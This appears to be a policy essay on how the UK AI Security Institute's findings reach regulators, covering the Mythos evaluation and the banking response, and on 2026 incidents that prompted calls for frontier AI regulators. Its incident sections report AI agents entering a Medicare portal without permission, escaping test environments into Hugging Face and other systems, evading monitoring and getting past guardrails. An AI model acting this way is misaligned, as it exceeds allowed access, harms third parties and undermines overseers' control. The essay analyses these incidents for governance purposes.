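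For the triage assistant, the MHRA could keep 1,000 hospital cases and ask the institute to run them on each new version of the model. If the old version ranks 10 patients too low and the new one 14, chance could easily explain the difference, since the gap between two such counts typically varies by about five (√(10 + 14) ≈ 4.9). Chance would be a poor explanation if the new version ranked 25 too low. If the institute had to report any increase of more than ten errors, it would report the second result but not the first. The two bodies may disagree about the threshold, but they can discuss it before anything goes wrong.

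The agreement also needs deadlines, perhaps a phone call within a day for an urgent finding and a written account within a week. The usual two-year review also looks slow. At the institute's February 2026 estimate of a doubling every 4.7 months, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about 34-fold between reviews.

The NCSC's arrangement for secrets would transfer easily. A few cleared officials at each regulator could receive the conclusion, how sure the testers are, and which kinds of firm should worry, without the method that would help an attacker. But if the regulator later wants to act against a company, the company can demand to see the evidence. A regulator would do better to treat a secret finding as a tip and then use its own powers to collect evidence.

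The institute could publish its findings about the model, and the regulator could publish what firms should do in response. Each should see the other's draft to protect accuracy, but this also gives ministers a chance to soften an awkward finding, since the institute is part of their department. A clause letting either side publish after a fixed delay, even if the other objects, would reduce that risk.

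Neither 2023 agreement requires anyone to respond to what they receive. The EU has a better model, in which its AI Office has four months to take up a national authority's case or explain its refusal. A British agreement could likewise require the regulator to reply in writing, even if only to say that it will do nothing. It should also name a minister to receive any finding that no regulator has the power to act on. Otherwise, nobody might have to deal with the institute's most serious findings.

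The institute and the MHRA could disagree about the evidence or about what to do. If the MHRA thinks a test exaggerates a fault, the two bodies can agree on a second test and publish both results. If the MHRA accepts the test but decides the assistant may stay on sale, the MHRA should have the final say, because it has to defend its decisions in court and to Parliament. The ICO and the NCSC divided responsibility in this way. Their agreement also lets the NCSC withdraw technical support if the ICO departs materially from its security framework. A safety institute should avoid that clause, because a regulator without its own experts could hardly risk disagreeing.

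### Legal limits on sharing

An agreement cannot override the law on confidential information, which is often stricter on what a regulator may give out than on what it may receive.

For finance, the main rule is in the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, Section 348* (2000). Information is confidential if it relates to a person's business or other affairs and the FCA or the Bank received it for its work under the Act. Neither may disclose it without the consent of the person who supplied it and, if different, the person it is about. The rule also binds anyone who gets the information from them, directly or indirectly, and breaking it is a crime. The rule does not apply to information that is already lawfully public, or that is summarised so that nobody could work out anything about a particular person.

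Suppose the FCA learns that a bank takes two months to install security updates. The institute would like to know this because it wants to test models against defences like those of real banks. The FCA could ask the bank for consent to share this, or tell the institute that a typical large bank takes between three and nine weeks.

It could also use an exception. Treasury regulations under the Act allow some disclosures, including those that help a regulator do its own job. Later amendments, such as *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Disclosure of Confidential Information) (Amendment)* (2014), have changed the lists of bodies that may give or receive such information. So the law allows more sharing than section 348 alone suggests, but a regulator needs a legal basis for each disclosure, which its lawyers will want to check.

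Borrowing staff may be the neatest solution. Section 348 also covers experts whom a regulator instructs and people it engages to provide services, so the Bank could probably engage one of the institute's testers. The tester could then see supervisory information and use it to design better tests, but would have to keep it secret, as the Bank's own staff do, even from colleagues at the institute.

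Confidentiality can also stop a regulator from passing on what the institute tells it. The institute might tell the FCA that one developer's safeguards are easy to defeat. If the FCA receives this for its work under the Act, the information becomes confidential, and the FCA would need consent from both the institute and the developer, or an exception, before warning banks. The summary exception may not cover an anonymous warning, because there are so few leading developers that banks could work out which one the FCA meant.

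According to the ICO's agreement with the centre, data protection law lets a body give the ICO information it needs for its functions, regardless of any other law. A promise of confidentiality to a developer would therefore probably not stop the institute from reporting misuse of personal data. The ICO itself may disclose information about an identifiable person or business only on certain grounds, such as when its own work or the public interest requires it.

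GCHQ may disclose information only as far as its functions or criminal proceedings require. This is one reason the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, insists on a hacked company's consent before sharing its information. The institute is not part of GCHQ, but it works with the NCSC, and some of its information will have come from there. People cannot obtain that material through freedom of information requests, even after a regulator receives it.

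### Claude Mythos and the banks

The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview is the best public record of a finding moving from an institute to regulators. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and limited it to selected partners because it could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The UK institute tested the model and published the results that month.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos was the first model to complete a long simulated attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target. The institute advised organisations to take basic precautions, such as installing updates and controlling access, and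 referred them to the NCSC, but it made no recommendation to any regulator.

Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026) reported that the Bank already planned to put Mythos on the agenda of the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group within two weeks, with the Treasury, the FCA and the NCSC present. At about the same time Narayan, the AI minister, called Mythos the most capable model the institute had evaluated for cyber, according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*. Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reported that the resilience group met on 22 April and concluded that the industry was "prepared".

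The authorities sounded less comfortable three weeks later. On 15 May the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement, which the FCA published on its website. They told financial firms that the cyber abilities of frontier models already exceeded those of a skilled practitioner, at greater speed and scale and lower cost. Firms that had neglected basic security would become more and more exposed. They asked firms to act in five areas:

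- Boards and senior managers should understand the risk and direct money accordingly, including to systems that their makers no longer support.
- Firms should find, rank and fix weaknesses faster and in larger numbers, with automation where it is suitable.
- They should manage the same risk in their suppliers and in open-source software.
- They should limit what an attacker could reach, and consider defences that use AI.
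- They should be able to respond to an attack and recover quickly.

In a note at the end of the statement, the authorities said they did not intend to set new expectations. The statement still mattered, because the existing operational resilience rules depend on what is likely to go wrong. They require firms to be able to keep their important services running, or restore them in time, through "severe but plausible" disruption. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, told the Commons Treasury Committee in a letter on 9 July that frontier AI raises the bar for what counts as such a scenario (Bailey, 2026).

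The most promising route for an institute's findings is through rules that refer to foreseeable risk, because a regulator can use a new finding under them at once. If its rules list fixed requirements, it has to rewrite them first. For example, a bank that has decided its payments must never stop for more than a day might reasonably have tested in 2025 whether it could recover from the failure of one supplier. If attackers can now hit several suppliers at once, a plan for one failure is no longer enough, even though the rules haven't changed.

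### Did the statement use the evaluation?

The authorities' statement referred firms to guidance from the NCSC, the industry group and the financial regulators, but mentioned neither the institute nor Mythos. On 4 June a Treasury minister, Lord Livermore, answered a parliamentary question about AI and the financial system. He described the Treasury's work with the industry and the joint statement, and said technical advice from the NCSC and the UK institute had supported this work (Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services* (2026)). On 16 June a minister in the House of Lords, answering a question about the tests of Anthropic's models, said the government had worked with the NCSC to advise companies and regulators.

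Bailey wrote that the Bank could draw on the institute's guidance and expertise, and that the institute had attended the industry group's meeting in May. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published two days before his letter, described the same meeting without mentioning the institute.

The institute's advice therefore very probably informed the statement. No public document shows what the advice was, or whether it rested on the Mythos evaluation or on the institute's wider testing. The statement's wording suggests that the authorities used the institute's findings more loosely than they would have through a formal channel. The institute had limited its conclusion to weakly defended systems, but the authorities told firms without qualification that models were outperforming skilled practitioners. Bailey restored the limit in July, writing that success in simulations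 does not show that models can reliably attack well-defended targets.

The authorities had some reason to leave the limit out in May, since a bank gains little from waiting for proof that the danger has reached it. But other readers could not tell that anything was missing. An interface agreement could have dealt with this by letting the institute check how regulators described its results.

By July the Bank was citing the institute openly. The *Financial Stability Report* linked to the institute's Trends Report, and Bailey's letter cited its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When UK Finance summarised the report's warnings for banks, it also connected them with the institute's evidence. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026), the committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, endorsed the joint statement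 and called for better coordination between regulators, the Treasury and the rest of government.

The authorities took 38 days from the announcement of Mythos to the joint statement, which is fast for three public bodies, and they did it without a memorandum. But finance had advantages that few sectors share, including an established forum, a well-funded regulator and rules that suited the problem. Dame Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, had asked Bailey who was leading. He replied that regulators, government and the security agencies shared responsibility for cyber resilience in finance. That arrangement can work for a while on goodwill, but nobody can be held responsible if a warning doesn't reach the right people.

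### What the authorities could not ask of Anthropic

The joint statement was addressed to banks, insurers and the companies that run payment and trading systems. The authorities had no power to make Anthropic submit Mythos for testing, delay its release, repair its safeguards or let British banks use it to find weaknesses in their own systems. In July Bailey wrote that the Bank was engaging with AI providers, but this depended on the providers' willingness to talk. The *Financial Stability Report* acknowledged that the pace of finding and fixing weaknesses would depend partly on people outside regulated firms, including frontier developers.

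Since 2023 the Treasury has been able to bring some technology suppliers under financial regulation by designating them as critical third parties. It had designated none by April 2026, when Hillier complained that the powers were "sitting unused", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) reported that the Treasury named the first four on 10 July, companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups. All four provide cloud computing or similar technology, and the Treasury named no company for its work on AI models.

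The committee has said that the government may need to consider designating AI firms as well, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). That would help with the danger that many banks come to rely on the same model and it fails. It would do little about the danger from Mythos, which was that others might use it effectively to cause harm. HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024) explains that the Treasury may designate a supplier only if a failure or disruption of its services to financial firms could threaten the financial system.

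The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) adds that oversight covers only a supplier's systemic services to the financial sector. Regulators can therefore examine the cloud services Google sells to British banks, but designation gives them no authority over how Google trains or releases Gemini.

Raconteur's *UK regulators and banks to hold urgent meeting* reports that in April the government was also considering standard tests for the AI models that British banks use, after the Bank warned that voluntary monitoring was neither frequent nor systematic enough. Such tests could give the institute a regular role in financial supervision. Regulators would learn about the models banks buy, but an attacker may well use a different one.

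### Would developers share less?

Developers may cooperate less with an institute if what they share can lead to a penalty. Some hacked companies have had the same worry. *ICO and NCSC sign joint MOU*, a note by the London law firm Slaughter and May, reported that clients sometimes ask, "if we tell the NCSC, will it tell the ICO?" Under the 2023 agreement, the NCSC will not tell the ICO unless the company consents.

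A simple calculation shows when the worry should change a developer's behaviour. Suppose a developer suspects a fault in its model. The institute's help in fixing it is worth *b* to the developer, and the fine for the fault is *L*. If the developer shares the model, there is a chance *p* that the finding leads to a fine, perhaps with a discount *c* for cooperating. If it shares nothing, there is still a chance *q* that the regulator finds out. Sharing makes financial sense when

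*b* > *L*[*p*(1 − *c*) − *q*].

With invented figures of £2 million for the help, £20 million for the fine, *p* = 50%, *q* = 10% and no discount, sharing adds £8 million to the expected fine in return for £2 million of help, so the developer keeps quiet. Governments can change that in three ways:

- They can require the developer's consent before the institute tells the regulator. Then *p* falls to *q*, because sharing makes a fine no more likely, and the developer shares.
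- They can reward cooperation. In this example a discount of more than 60% is enough.
- They can get better at finding faults without help. Once *q* passes 40%, hiding no longer pays.

The ICO and the NCSC use the first method and a weak form of the second. The ICO promised to look favourably on victims of major attacks who work with the NCSC, but it promised only to consider giving more detail on how this would affect a fine. Companies that cannot estimate the reduction will probably assume there won't be one.

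The consent rule suits hacked companies better than AI developers. A hacked company needs help quickly, and the public usually gains if it gets that help. A developer may be the source of the danger. If it could veto what the institute told the Bank about its model, the Bank would hear mainly the findings that the developer did not mind. An agreement could send findings about what a model can do to any regulator that needs them, as happened with the Mythos results. Findings about weaknesses in a developer's safeguards would also go to regulators, so that they could protect the firms they oversee, but they could not use those findings to fine the developer.

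*Looking ahead* (2025), a paper from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative on cooperation between the UK institute and the EU's AI Office, makes a similar distinction. It suggests that the two communicate regularly about risk monitoring and incidents, but work separately where confidentiality or differing priorities require it. It also notes that the institute handles companies' proprietary information, while the AI Office is a regulator. A developer that shares a model with the institute therefore has good reason to ask what information will reach the AI Office.

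The Mythos case is mild evidence against the worry that developers will withhold models from an institute whose findings reach regulators. The institute published results that alarmed financial regulators, and within about two months Anthropic had let it test two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, before their release. But Anthropic risked little, because no financial regulator could fine it and evidence of a model's ability is also good advertising. The tension between access and enforcement already exists in data protection, where the ICO has authority over developers. Britain has not tested it for most other dangers, because nobody can yet penalise a developer based on an institute's finding.

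In the Lords on 16 June, a peer said that the institute had found ways around Fable 5's safeguards before launch and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. He asked for a statutory power to delay dangerous models. The minister did not dispute his account and replied that sector regulators were best placed to know the risks in their fields. None of those regulators could have stopped the launch, however quickly the institute had told them what it found.

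## Incidents in 2026 and the turn to frontier regulators

In June 2026, a British minister told the Lords that sector regulators were best placed to know the risks in their fields. That same month, an AI agent made by OpenAI got into an Australian government portal without permission. The Australian government learned of this in September and announced an AI safety regulator on 10 November, less than a year after its National AI Plan had ruled out a standalone AI law.

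### The Medicare incident

The portal holds statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent's task was to collect public health data. It went into three government websites, where it gathered publicly available information but also opened private files of general Medicare data, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a report by the news aggregator Head Topics. OpenAI has said that the access was unintentional and that it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, according to *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a report by the Czech television channel ČT24 based on Reuters.

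OpenAI did not notice the breach until August, at least a month after it happened. It told the government in September by emailing a public inbox. About a week earlier, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September, according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. That seems fair about the data. The delay is more worrying, because the agency that ran the portal apparently did not notice the intrusion either, so the government depended entirely on OpenAI to find and disclose it. In October OpenAI and Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that reporting such incidents was voluntary and that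 they would welcome a legal duty to do so, ČT24 reported.

Head Topics reported that the agent had broken no current law, but nobody has tested this. The Australian Federal Police told the inquiry that it had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. A prosecutor would normally have to show what somebody at the company knew or intended, which is hard when software determined the method. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

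### Australia's planned regulator

In July, about two months before his government heard of the Medicare breach, Albanese had announced that Labor would legislate national AI standards covering AI companies and data centres. The breach therefore can't have prompted the decision to legislate, but it may well explain why the plan now includes a regulator and a reporting duty, which ministers announced alongside the results of a review of the incident.

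The prime minister's department ran that review with five other bodies, including the Australian institute and Services Australia, which runs Medicare, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government accepted all 18 recommendations but did not publish the report behind them. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Marles said the report showed Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections". Outsiders can't check that, or whether the evidence favoured a new body over better use of existing ones.

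Two of the recommendations concern companies directly. One is that the government should consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that covers misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. According to Head Topics, companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties. The ICO and the NCSC made a similar but vaguer promise to hacked companies in 2023.

The other asks officials to consider criminal law reforms, including an offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. A prosecutor would have to show that the company was responsible for developing the model, that the model did something harmful, and that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The prosecutor would not have to prove that an employee intended the harm. Australia has had an offence of this type since 2024 for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials. The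 difficult part is deciding which steps are reasonable, and a court could use the planned safety standards to do so. The police could enforce such an offence without a new regulator.

The new regulator would be able to impose "significant penalties" on AI companies that breach their safety and security duties, refuse independent checks of their models, or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. *Information Age* reported that the Australian institute would carry out the independent assessments, while Head Topics and ČT24 reported that the regulator would evaluate models itself. If *Information Age* is right, Australia will separate testing from enforcement while giving the tester legal backing. If the regulator builds its own testing team, the institute could lose much of its purpose, or at least many of its staff.

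Ministers promised more detail on the standards by the end of 2026 and a bill in 2027. The bill will have to settle how the regulator works with the TGA, the eSafety Commissioner and others. It could reuse the rule from the government's 2024 consultation, which let sector laws take precedence wherever they already met the standard.

### Escapes from test environments

The Medicare agent was one of several that accessed systems they shouldn't have in 2026. In the most serious known case, OpenAI disclosed in July that a combination of its models had escaped an environment built for testing their hacking skills and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI later found that the models had also used exposed passwords and keys on other public services, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

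The UK institute has published research on what it calls cheating, in which a model goes beyond its task or breaks its rules. According to Mondaq, the research suggests that cheating could become harder to detect and more damaging as models become more capable, particularly in cybersecurity.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own cyber tests and found that its models had reached the internet and compromised the systems of three organisations. It said a misunderstanding with the company running the tests had left the models connected. By the end of September, Google and Meta had confirmed containment failures too. Fladgate cited an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had gone beyond acceptable bounds. That total includes behaviour such as evading monitoring, getting past guardrails and opening unauthorised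 channels between agents, so it is not a count of break-ins.

Careful testers have the same problem. In one exercise in July, agents being tested by the UK's AI Security Institute took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. The institute had given them internet access and switched off some of their safety filters, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. But at that rate, 30 such trials carry about a 92% chance of at least one incident (1 − 0.918³⁰ ≈ 0.92). Developers run far more tests than that, so they need test environments that contain a model even when it misbehaves. A rule on containment should bind every organisation that tests powerful models, including government ones.

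The institute contained its incident within about an hour of discovery and published an account a week later. If it had also been the regulator, it would have had to investigate itself.

### The UK government waits

Britain had no new legal duties for developers when these incidents began. In April, Narayan had repeated the established position that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, while the institute gathered evidence. In a Lords debate on 4 June, a peer who had served in the government that wrote the white paper opposed a single AI regulator and named the institute as the thing Britain was doing well (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

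When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July, Labour had not yet kept its promise of binding rules for frontier developers. Peers complained that the legislation promised under his predecessor, Keir Starmer, had never appeared, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. In August Narayan defended voluntary testing but did not rule out making it a legal requirement, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

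By the autumn Narayan sounded less interested in a bill. At Labour's conference he claimed that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build one and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this to John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, who thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a civil claim from the owners, but this is not a ban.

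Narayan's argument would be weak even if he were right about copyright. American companies developed the models in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, and a British ban on training would not stop an agent from reaching a British website.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a private member's bill in September that would ban superintelligence. ControlAI drafted the bill, which defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security because it can disable or get round the authorities. It would also let the government monitor and restrict the "precursors" of such systems. Private members' bills rarely become law, and this one has no government backing.

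Burnham's government also combined business and science in a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. At the end of November, the institute's website still listed it under the old science department. Because the institute has no statute of its own, ministers can move or rename it whenever they reorganise Whitehall, which is a practical reason for the legal footing Labour once planned.

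### Two committees, two regulators

Both parliamentary reports that autumn called for a bill and a new regulator, but the committees had different concerns. Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose report of 14 September was mainly about people harmed by AI. Its examples include sexual deepfakes of women and girls, profiling that affects Black and minority ethnic prisoners most, software that flags workers for discipline without good reason, and face scanning in public places. The committee found the law "patchy and confused". It thought that many regulators dealt with some of the harm but nobody coordinated them, and that developers could too easily pass liability to the weaker organisations that use their systems.

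It wanted Parliament to ban the most dangerous uses and regulate the others according to risk. According to Ludlam and colleagues, its new body could test systems from any sector before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones. They pointed out that an Act would take time to draft and so could not address the immediate risks. The government's reply was due by 14 November.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took the escapes as the starting point for its inquiry. In October it heard first from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. It then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, followed by the institute and senior officials. The companies said they would not release unsafe models. But according to the Society for Computers and Law (SCL), the evidence showed that they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether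 their models meet them. Former staff described contracts and financial incentives that discourage people from speaking up.

In November the committee listed ten gaps in the UK's safeguards, and nine of them concern what a developer does or what an official can make it do:

- Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are unacceptable.
- No law gives officials access to models or requires independent checks of developers' safety claims.
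- Controls on training, testing and internal use are weak.
- Developers need not produce evidence of safety before release, and need not report incidents or near misses.
- Nobody can stop an unsafe release, and safeguards are too weak for models that nobody can recall once they are public.
- Whistleblowers lack protection.

The tenth is the lack of clear liability and redress for people whom AI harms, which is closer to the human rights committee's subject.

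The business committee wanted a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the institute. The regulator would be able to order independent checks, pause risky training and tests, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. The institute would give them technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce their decisions.

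The committee therefore kept the distinction between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it, but gave the decision some legal force. At present, the institute's staff have the awkward task of choosing how much danger counts as alarming. Under the committee's plan, ministers would make that choice and defend it in public.

### The institute's letter

On 29 November the institute's two directors warned the Prime Minister that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this trend was accelerating (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They were highly uncertain how far it would go, and whether AI might eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. They believed, also with high uncertainty, that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (LBC, *Burnham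 warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*). They saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

The next day, Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons select committees. He had already spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and his office published the letter that afternoon. The letter put its uncertainty next to its conclusion, and Burnham read out both. The financial authorities had dropped a similar qualification from their joint statement in May.

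His response was mostly international. He wanted the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on four guardrails, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Humans should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. The public should be able to trust that AI serves good ends and is kept from criminals. The institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting.

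Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked companies to be transparent and work with the institute. The statement did not mention an AI bill or a new AI regulator.

Two of the guardrails, on reporting and on independent checks, match gaps that the business committee had listed 12 days earlier. The committee wanted both in British law and warned that seeking an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. The government took up both measures but not the call to put them in law. There is a decent argument for starting abroad, where the companies and most of the danger are. But the G20 may agree on very little that binds American developers, because President Trump had written in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*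 (2026).

### How the three proposals differ

| | Australia's planned regulator | Business committee | Human rights committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | AI developers, under standards due by the end of 2026 | Developers of designated high-risk systems, from training onwards | Developers and users of AI in every sector |
| Main powers | Penalties for unsafe practice, refusing independent checks or slow reporting | Order checks; pause training and tests; delay, prohibit or suspend services | Test systems before sale, withdraw risky ones, set codes, punish wrongdoing |
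| Testing and the institute | The institute assesses models, by one account | Independent evaluators check developers' claims; the institute advises ministers on limits | The regulator can test for itself |
| Left to sector regulators | Probably most uses, under existing law | Most uses; ministers must explain how old and new laws fit together | Their own statutes, with the new body covering AI alongside them |
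| Stage reached | Government policy, with a bill due in 2027 | Recommendation, 18 November 2026 | Recommendation, 14 September 2026 |

The business committee's body is close to a frontier regulator, and Australia's will probably be too once the standards define who it covers. The human rights committee wants a dedicated AI regulator. Neither Australia nor the business committee adopted ControlAI's idea of turning the institute into the regulator.

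The Australian plan relies on penalties, and unlike the business committee's plan, the announcement did not include a power to stop a release. The difference matters especially for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A fine can make a company more careful next time, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied. The business committee noted that Chinese developers are producing more and more of these models, and that most leading AI developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction.

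### Which failures needed a new regulator?

The Medicare case involved at least four failures. A government portal failed to keep an intruder out, the agent went where it had no permission to go, OpenAI took a month or more to notice, and OpenAI then reported the incident late and to the wrong place. Better rules could address all four, but different bodies might enforce them.

Existing bodies were already responsible for the portal, and a regulator for AI developers would not have repaired it. In May, a month before the breach, the Australian government warned its agencies that frontier AI made old systems and poor security habits more dangerous. Its *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* predicted a "vulnerability storm". iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reported that agencies could protect themselves by getting the basics right,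 without the most advanced models.

In late November, a cyberattack forced services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline. Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, but investigators had not identified them. He ordered a review of every department's defences and promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The requirement does not yet cover government services, and ministers have committed only to reviewing whether it should.

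Existing regulators can do a lot about how firms prepare for AI risks. In September the FCA published a review of how financial firms were preparing for models with hacking skills. According to TLT (2026), it found that firms' governance, controls and human oversight mattered more than which model they used.

Addressing late reporting would require a new legal duty, but probably not a new body. Australian organisations must already report serious breaches of personal data under privacy law, but that would not have helped here if the agent never reached patients' records. Since 2025, larger Australian businesses have also had to tell the Australian Signals Directorate within 72 hours if they pay a ransom to hackers. Australia's parliament could add incidents caused by AI agents to that system fairly quickly, and the NCSC could receive similar reports in Britain.

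If OpenAI had had to report the breach within 72 hours of discovering it, the government would have heard in August instead of September, but the breach would still have gone undiscovered for a month or more. Burke said that the time between somebody finding a weakness and somebody exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours, which is less than half of even a 24-hour deadline. Prompt reports would still help officials find other victims and see patterns, if the reports go to people who can interpret them. According to written evidence published by UK Parliament, the British bill did not require anyone to share incident information with the institute.

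The other two failures, like the escape into Hugging Face, happened inside the developer. Somebody would need to be able to check that a company monitors its agents, keeps records of what they do and tests them in an environment they can't escape. Sector regulators can't do this because no sector is involved yet. According to ITPro, the ICO said in August that it was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after the incidents, but data protection law will help only where personal data is involved. The UK institute can only advise, as Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*.

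Courts may also be able to restrain developers. Florida is seeking restrictions on how OpenAI develops future models as part of a child safety lawsuit, according to TLT. An Australian or British court would find it harder to enforce such an order against an American company.

So the incidents are strong evidence for new duties on developers and for an official with the power to inspect them, but weaker evidence that the official must work for a new agency. Parliament could give the job to Ofcom, which already employs AI specialists, and Australia's 2024 consultation included the option of widening an existing regulator's powers. The case for a separate body is that supervising a few laboratories has little in common with supervising broadcasters, and that a regulator with many other duties may put the laboratories last. I find that persuasive for Britain, where the institute's staff could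 help a new regulator learn the job, but less so for a country that would have to start from nothing.

The escapes have almost no bearing on most of the harms that worried the human rights committee. A frontier regulator could have prevented every escape without changing the prisoner's profile or the worker's disciplinary record. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told a parliamentary committee that AI in Britain is regulated "only incidentally and not well". The gaps he described, in areas such as recruitment and benefits, existed before any agent escaped. A government that creates a frontier regulator may be tempted to think it has dealt with AI.

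### What a new body would cost

The most certain drawback of a new regulator is delay. The European Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules on model developers until two years after the Act came into force. If Australia or Britain passed a law in late 2027 and took as long, its regulator would start work in late 2029. In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute thought that a frontier regulator might eventually be needed, but noted disagreement over whether to create one soon or leave it to a later bill, because standards and the science of AI risk were still immature. The science is still immature, as the institute's letter shows, but the incidents have made waiting riskier. A government could reduce the delay by passing the reporting duty first, with an existing agency receiving the reports, and setting up the regulator afterwards.

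Whether regulators duplicate each other's work depends on how broadly the law defines what it covers. The business committee wants a new assessment whenever a system's capabilities, safeguards or use change materially. Suppose a vendor builds the triage assistant on a model that the regulator has designated as high-risk. Medical triage might count as a material change of use, and the frontier regulator would then assess the model again while the MHRA or an Approved Body assessed the device. Parliament could prevent this by limiting the frontier regulator to changes made by the model's developer. The human rights committee's body would overlap more with the MHRA, because both could decide whether the assistant stays on sale.

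Staff may be harder to find than money. The British Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. But a new regulator would recruit from the same small group of specialists as the institute, the NCSC, the AI Office and the developers, who pay more. Prins Ralston, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, asked about his government's plan, "Where are those people?" The society wants defined skill requirements for anyone who tests high-risk models or investigates serious incidents.

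If the regulator hires the institute's best testers, the country will have an enforcer but be less able to find violations. The regulator would do less damage by borrowing staff for fixed periods or commissioning tests from the institute.

A regulator would also change how developers treat the institute. They have given it models early partly because it can't punish them. But voluntary access had already failed when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, and the companies seem less opposed to regulation since the incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic welcomed a reporting duty and, in September, proposed that outside evaluators should have permanent access to check developers' safety measures. Fladgate reported that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly backed his call for slower development.

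The companies' support should not count for too much. Amodei also asked for an exemption from competition law so that the leading companies could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, suspected "moat digging", meaning that the companies want rules that keep smaller rivals out. A company that is willing to report incidents may still strongly oppose an order to pause a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The business committee's regulator would have the power to order such a pause, and the first use of that power would test the companies' cooperation much better than anything they said in 2026.

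Australia has an extra reason to worry about cooperation. It wants AI companies to train models there because it expects this to give its authorities more "access and influence", but it has refused to weaken its copyright law to attract them and now plans to fine them. Ministers may come under pressure to soften the standards in return for investment. The regulator's independence from the department trying to attract the companies will matter at least as much as the size of its fines.
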